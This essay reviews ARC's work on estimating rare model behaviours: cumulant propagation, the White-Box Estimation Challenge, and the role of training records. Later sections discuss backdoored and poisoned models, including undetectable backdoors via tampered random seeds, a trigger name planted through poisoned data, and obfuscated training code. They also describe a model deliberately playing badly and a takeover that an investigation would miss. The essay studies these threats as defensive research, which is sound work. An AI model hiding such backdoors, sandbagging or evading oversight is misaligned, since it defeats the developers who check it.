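Suppose a training algorithm generates millions of random networks and keeps the one that happens to fail most often. Nothing in that network's structure explains why it fails so much. An explaining algorithm that followed the search can include in its advice that the network is unusually unlucky, but it has no short proof of this, so the estimator has to use the advice without verifying it.

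The example of random functions shows why checking such a claim would multiply the running time by the size of the parameters. Suppose P bits of parameters select one of 2ᴾ random functions, each with N possible inputs, and someone picks the function whose average output is furthest from 50%. Its average will differ from 50% by about √(P ln 2 / 2N).

To match the accuracy of n random runs, the estimator needs a typical error of at most 1/(2√n). If N is more than about 1.4Pn, even the most extreme function is close enough to 50% that the estimator can answer 50% without running it. If N is smaller, the estimator may have to run the function on nearly every input, which can take up to about 1.4Pn runs instead of n. For a million bits of parameters and a budget of 10,000 runs, that is about 14 billion runs.

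Developers have good reason to trust advice from an explaining algorithm they run themselves, but much less reason to trust advice from whoever picked the unlucky network.

### Results for random weights

ARC's completed results are for problems in which the training algorithm just returns random weights, so the estimator needs no advice.

The first such problem was to estimate the chance that a random arrow points to the positive side of each of k random boundaries through the centre of a space. This is also the chance that every neuron in a random one-layer network is active. The chance depends on the angles between the boundaries, so it generally differs from 2⁻ᵏ, the value if they were independent. With two boundaries, it is 25% if their positive directions are at right angles and 27.8% if they are 80 degrees apart. ARC's estimator adds one boundary at a time and keeps the best simple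 polynomial approximation after each. The method is competitive with sampling and also works for random logical formulas, but ARC has no solution for boundaries produced by a learning algorithm.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of result to networks with several layers. Its method, *cumulant propagation*, describes the activity in each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are averages, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third order and above are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the activity departs from one.

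The method starts from inputs that follow a bell curve, so all their cumulants are known. When a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, the cumulants of the sums follow directly from those of the inputs. The method then approximates the ReLU function with a polynomial to work out the cumulants after ReLU. For example, a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ has an average of about 0.4σ after ReLU. The method repeats these steps for each layer to get the network's average output, without running the network on any input.

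Tracking cumulants to a higher order gives a better estimate but takes longer. For random networks of width n, Wu and colleagues found that tracking them up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ once the network is wide enough. For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, they proved that their best version is faster than sampling by a factor of n when the required accuracy is high. In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, using the same amount of computing, the squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

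They also tested the method on rare events, by making the final layer output 1 only when its input was above 3. Using as much compute as about 5,700 random runs, the method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability was close to two in 100 million. This is much more encouraging than Wu and Hilton's earlier experiment on small language models, in which importance sampling performed best. However, the networks in this test were untrained, unlike Wu and Hilton's models.

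Random weights rarely produce large high-order cumulants, so the method loses little accuracy by dropping them, but someone who chooses the weights can make those cumulants large. For example, suppose three fair coins are linked so that the third shows heads only when the other two match. Any two of the coins are independent, so all the covariances are zero. An estimator that drops cumulants above the second order therefore treats all three as independent and gives three heads a probability of 1/8, when the true probability is 1/4.

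The same trick with K + 1 coins makes an estimator fail if it tracks cumulants only up to order K. Tracking one more order multiplies the running time of the basic method by the width of the network, which was 256 in these tests, while the adversary only has to add another coin. Advice could remove this disadvantage by specifying which high-order cumulant to track.

### The white-box estimation challenge

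In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to improve on these methods. The contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, uses the same setting as Wu and colleagues. Entrants get the weights of a random network and have to estimate the average output of each neuron in its last layer within a fixed amount of computation. They could use any method, but the organisers expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely.

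According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep and allowed roughly as much computation as 65,000 runs.

*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes an entry that started with an analytic estimator, which scored worse than plain sampling. The entrant switched to a form of sampling that pairs each random input with its mirror image and adjusts the inputs so that their statistics match the known ones, and scored 23 times better. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, covers only methods that entrants chose to publish, and describes them as a heavily selected sample. One of those entrants had looked through 1,405 submissions and found 864 with better scores, nearly all undocumented.

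The depth of the networks probably explains much of sampling's advantage. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of cumulant propagation grows as (depth/width)ᴷ. This ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in the four-layer tests where cumulant propagation had beaten sampling. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, which returns the ratio to 1/64, but they still expected depth to cause difficulty. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant expected the winners to be announced on 15 November.

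The Phase 1 result is stronger evidence against ARC's current methods than against its principle, which requires only that some mechanistic method can keep up. Still, random networks should be the easiest case because they have no learned structure for the estimator to miss.

### Results for selected weights

Wu and colleagues did one experiment in which the weights were no longer random. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using a mechanistic estimate of its error instead of examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and a network stops being random as it learns.

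ARC's main attempt to handle selected weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, but training or an adversary can set the weights after it. Cumulant propagation fails here because the selected weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest, as in the coin example. ARC instead describes the network as a polynomial in its inputs and puts the coefficients into the advice. The coefficients fit in the advice as long as the hidden layer is wide enough for the required accuracy, and ARC believes an explaining algorithm could learn them alongside training.

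The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from those coefficients. Brute force is enough if the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input. When ARC described the work in 2025, it was still looking for an efficient method for other cases. A solution would hold for every choice of the later weights, including an adversary's, but it would not cover an adversary who controlled the random layer.

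Hilton said in the 2025 talk that an estimator may need advice that points out a backdoor, and that ARC had not shown that the principle works for realistic language models. Hilton expected trained models to be much harder than random ones, because the estimator has to find and use all of their structure. In June 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of improving an estimate by pointing out structure, and that continued failure to understand one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also said that it cannot yet explain the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of very small models trained on simple tasks, including one with only 432 parameters.

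ARC also does not know what form the advice should take. Winer's best guess is some kind of compressed description. For example, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random seed determines every weight of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human games, but running that program means repeating the whole training. Longer programs could produce the same weights faster, and Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of such programs, which would make it a condensed record of training.

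### Christiano's comparison with billiard balls

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, argues that all this is an extension of ordinary science. In *Returning to ARC*, published in August, Christiano imagines simulating billiard balls on a table and finding that they gather on one side, although a simple analysis predicted an even spread. Surprises like this are common in mathematics and physics. Christiano writes that in essentially every case, people have eventually understood the mechanism well enough to predict the results approximately. Physicists assume that an unexplained result has an explanation and keep working until they find it.

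Machine learning has no such record. We can measure what fraction of simple random maths problems the language model GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can predict that fraction by analysing the network. Christiano attributes this inability to size and complexity rather than to a difference in kind.

ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, so that if gradient descent can find a behaviour, a similar search can find its explanation. Christiano puts the chance that the second assumption is true below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems overtake its researchers. Those goals include explaining models trained on real-world data and answering questions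 that sampling cannot answer. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

The principle doesn't require that P = NP, which would make a huge family of apparently hard problems easy. A commenter called the plan a bet that P = NP, but the estimator only has to match random runs, which can't be used to distinguish a formula with no satisfying setting from a formula with just one. The plan's more ambitious goals do go beyond sampling, but only for models produced by training.

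The comparison with billiard balls is weaker when somebody has tried to prevent an explanation. An obfuscated program is deliberately made hard to understand, while nobody arranges billiard balls to mislead physicists. The program still has an explanation, which consists of the readable program it came from and the procedure that disguised it, so it is consistent with the first of Christiano's bets. But producing an obfuscated program is far easier than explaining it from the finished code, which contradicts the second bet unless the explainer can also use the record of how the program was made. A physicist can predict the balls from their positions, their speeds and the laws of motion, without knowing who set them up or why.

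### What the model knows

A complete explanation of a model would still leave out facts about its inputs. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, treating them as independent gives a probability of (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion, that a prompt has all three. But unkind people may also be more likely to lie, and an explanation of the model would not include that correlation because it is a fact about the world.

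ARC gives its usual answer, that the estimator needs only the information that the model has learned. If the model has learned that unkindness and untruth go together, the explanation of its weights should include this. If it hasn't, ARC thinks developers do not need to know this either. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but points out that it means giving up on predicting ordinary misbehaviour, since a model usually has no information about how often users will provoke it. ARC's answer works better for scheming, because a scheming model has to recognise its opportunities.

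Matolcsi's deeper objection is that "what the model knows" could mean either regularities that training has built into the weights or a belief that the model uses while planning, such as its estimate of how likely its signal for a coup is to appear.

Winer's account of training makes the first meaning somewhat more concrete. Whenever the model learns a fact, the explaining algorithm is supposed to add it to the advice. Suppose the model learns that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and no person knows this. If the model recommended the chemical in order to cause harm, the estimator would have the same fact and could account for the damage. Winer thinks extracting every such fact would be infeasible from a finished model but is probably feasible during training.

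The record of training still leaves out conclusions that the model reaches after training. For example, a model might read about a new computer in 2032 and infer that somebody will soon publish the factors of RSA-2048. Training would have taught it to make such inferences, but the record would not contain this one. The estimator could perhaps reach the same conclusion if developers gave it the same news, but they would have to keep updating the estimate after release.

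ARC's replies to comments under Christiano's post suggest a way to avoid defining beliefs. An explanation of a chess program would let an estimator predict how often it wins, with less computation than playing the games would take. If the program sometimes deliberately played badly, the explanation would never state that the program was not trying, but the predicted chance of winning those games would fall. Similarly, developers could ask for the probability that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong, without having to identify a plan beyond its effect on that probability. ARC accepts that this does not work directly for a takeover that an investigation would miss.

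That reply answers Matolcsi's question about meaning better than the question of whether the method works. When Matolcsi wrote in 2025, the evidence for ARC's approach to rare events was an experiment in which importance sampling had performed best and a theorem about a toy problem. The rare-event result of Wu and colleagues improves on both, but it concerns random networks with simple inputs, which are very different from a chatbot that searches the web while it writes.

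### Records that are missing or false

Winer concedes that analysing the weights would be hopeless if someone had obfuscated them, and gives this as the reason for watching the training instead. Watching the training works if a developer trains a readable network and a saboteur then disguises it, because the record contains the readable version. It plausibly also works for ordinary training on labelled examples, since Kaneko's theorem suggests that such training cannot install a rule that nobody else could learn from the same examples.

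However, the record has to start early enough to reveal tampering. In one of the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, the firm tampers only with the random numbers it starts from, then trains the network honestly. A record that began with the initial weights would look the same as an honest one. The record would have to show where the random numbers came from, or the developer would have to supply them.

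A saboteur could also hide something in the training algorithm. Suppose the algorithm contains an obfuscated program and copies it into the model. Under the "train and explain" principle, a suitable explaining algorithm still exists, since one could be written that contains the readable program. But a developer who has only the training algorithm may have no practical way to find that explaining algorithm, so the obfuscation problem has moved from the model to the code that trains it. This could become a practical concern as AI systems write more of that code.

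For the trained second layer, ARC wants one algorithm that can produce advice from the full record of any run of gradient descent, whatever function the network is learning. This goal is more useful because the developer would not need to know in advance whether someone had tampered with the data.

Many developers start from a finished model that another company trained, and have no record of how it was trained. If the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example asked the outside firm about its loan model, the firm could reply that there was nothing unusual about it, and the bank could not feasibly check that claim from the weights. The bank could demand the data, the code and the seed and repeat the training, but that would cost about as much as training the model, and the bank would have to choose a new seed. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's model can record its own changes,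 but not what was in the model before.

Poisoned data is less of a problem for describing the model, because the record of training includes the poisoned examples and their effect on the weights. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, an explaining algorithm that followed the weights could in principle have detected the link between the name Michael and German as it formed. But the estimator also needs to know how often the name will appear in use. If the attacker used the name only after developers had sampled the inputs, the estimated probability would be far too low even if the advice described the backdoor correctly.
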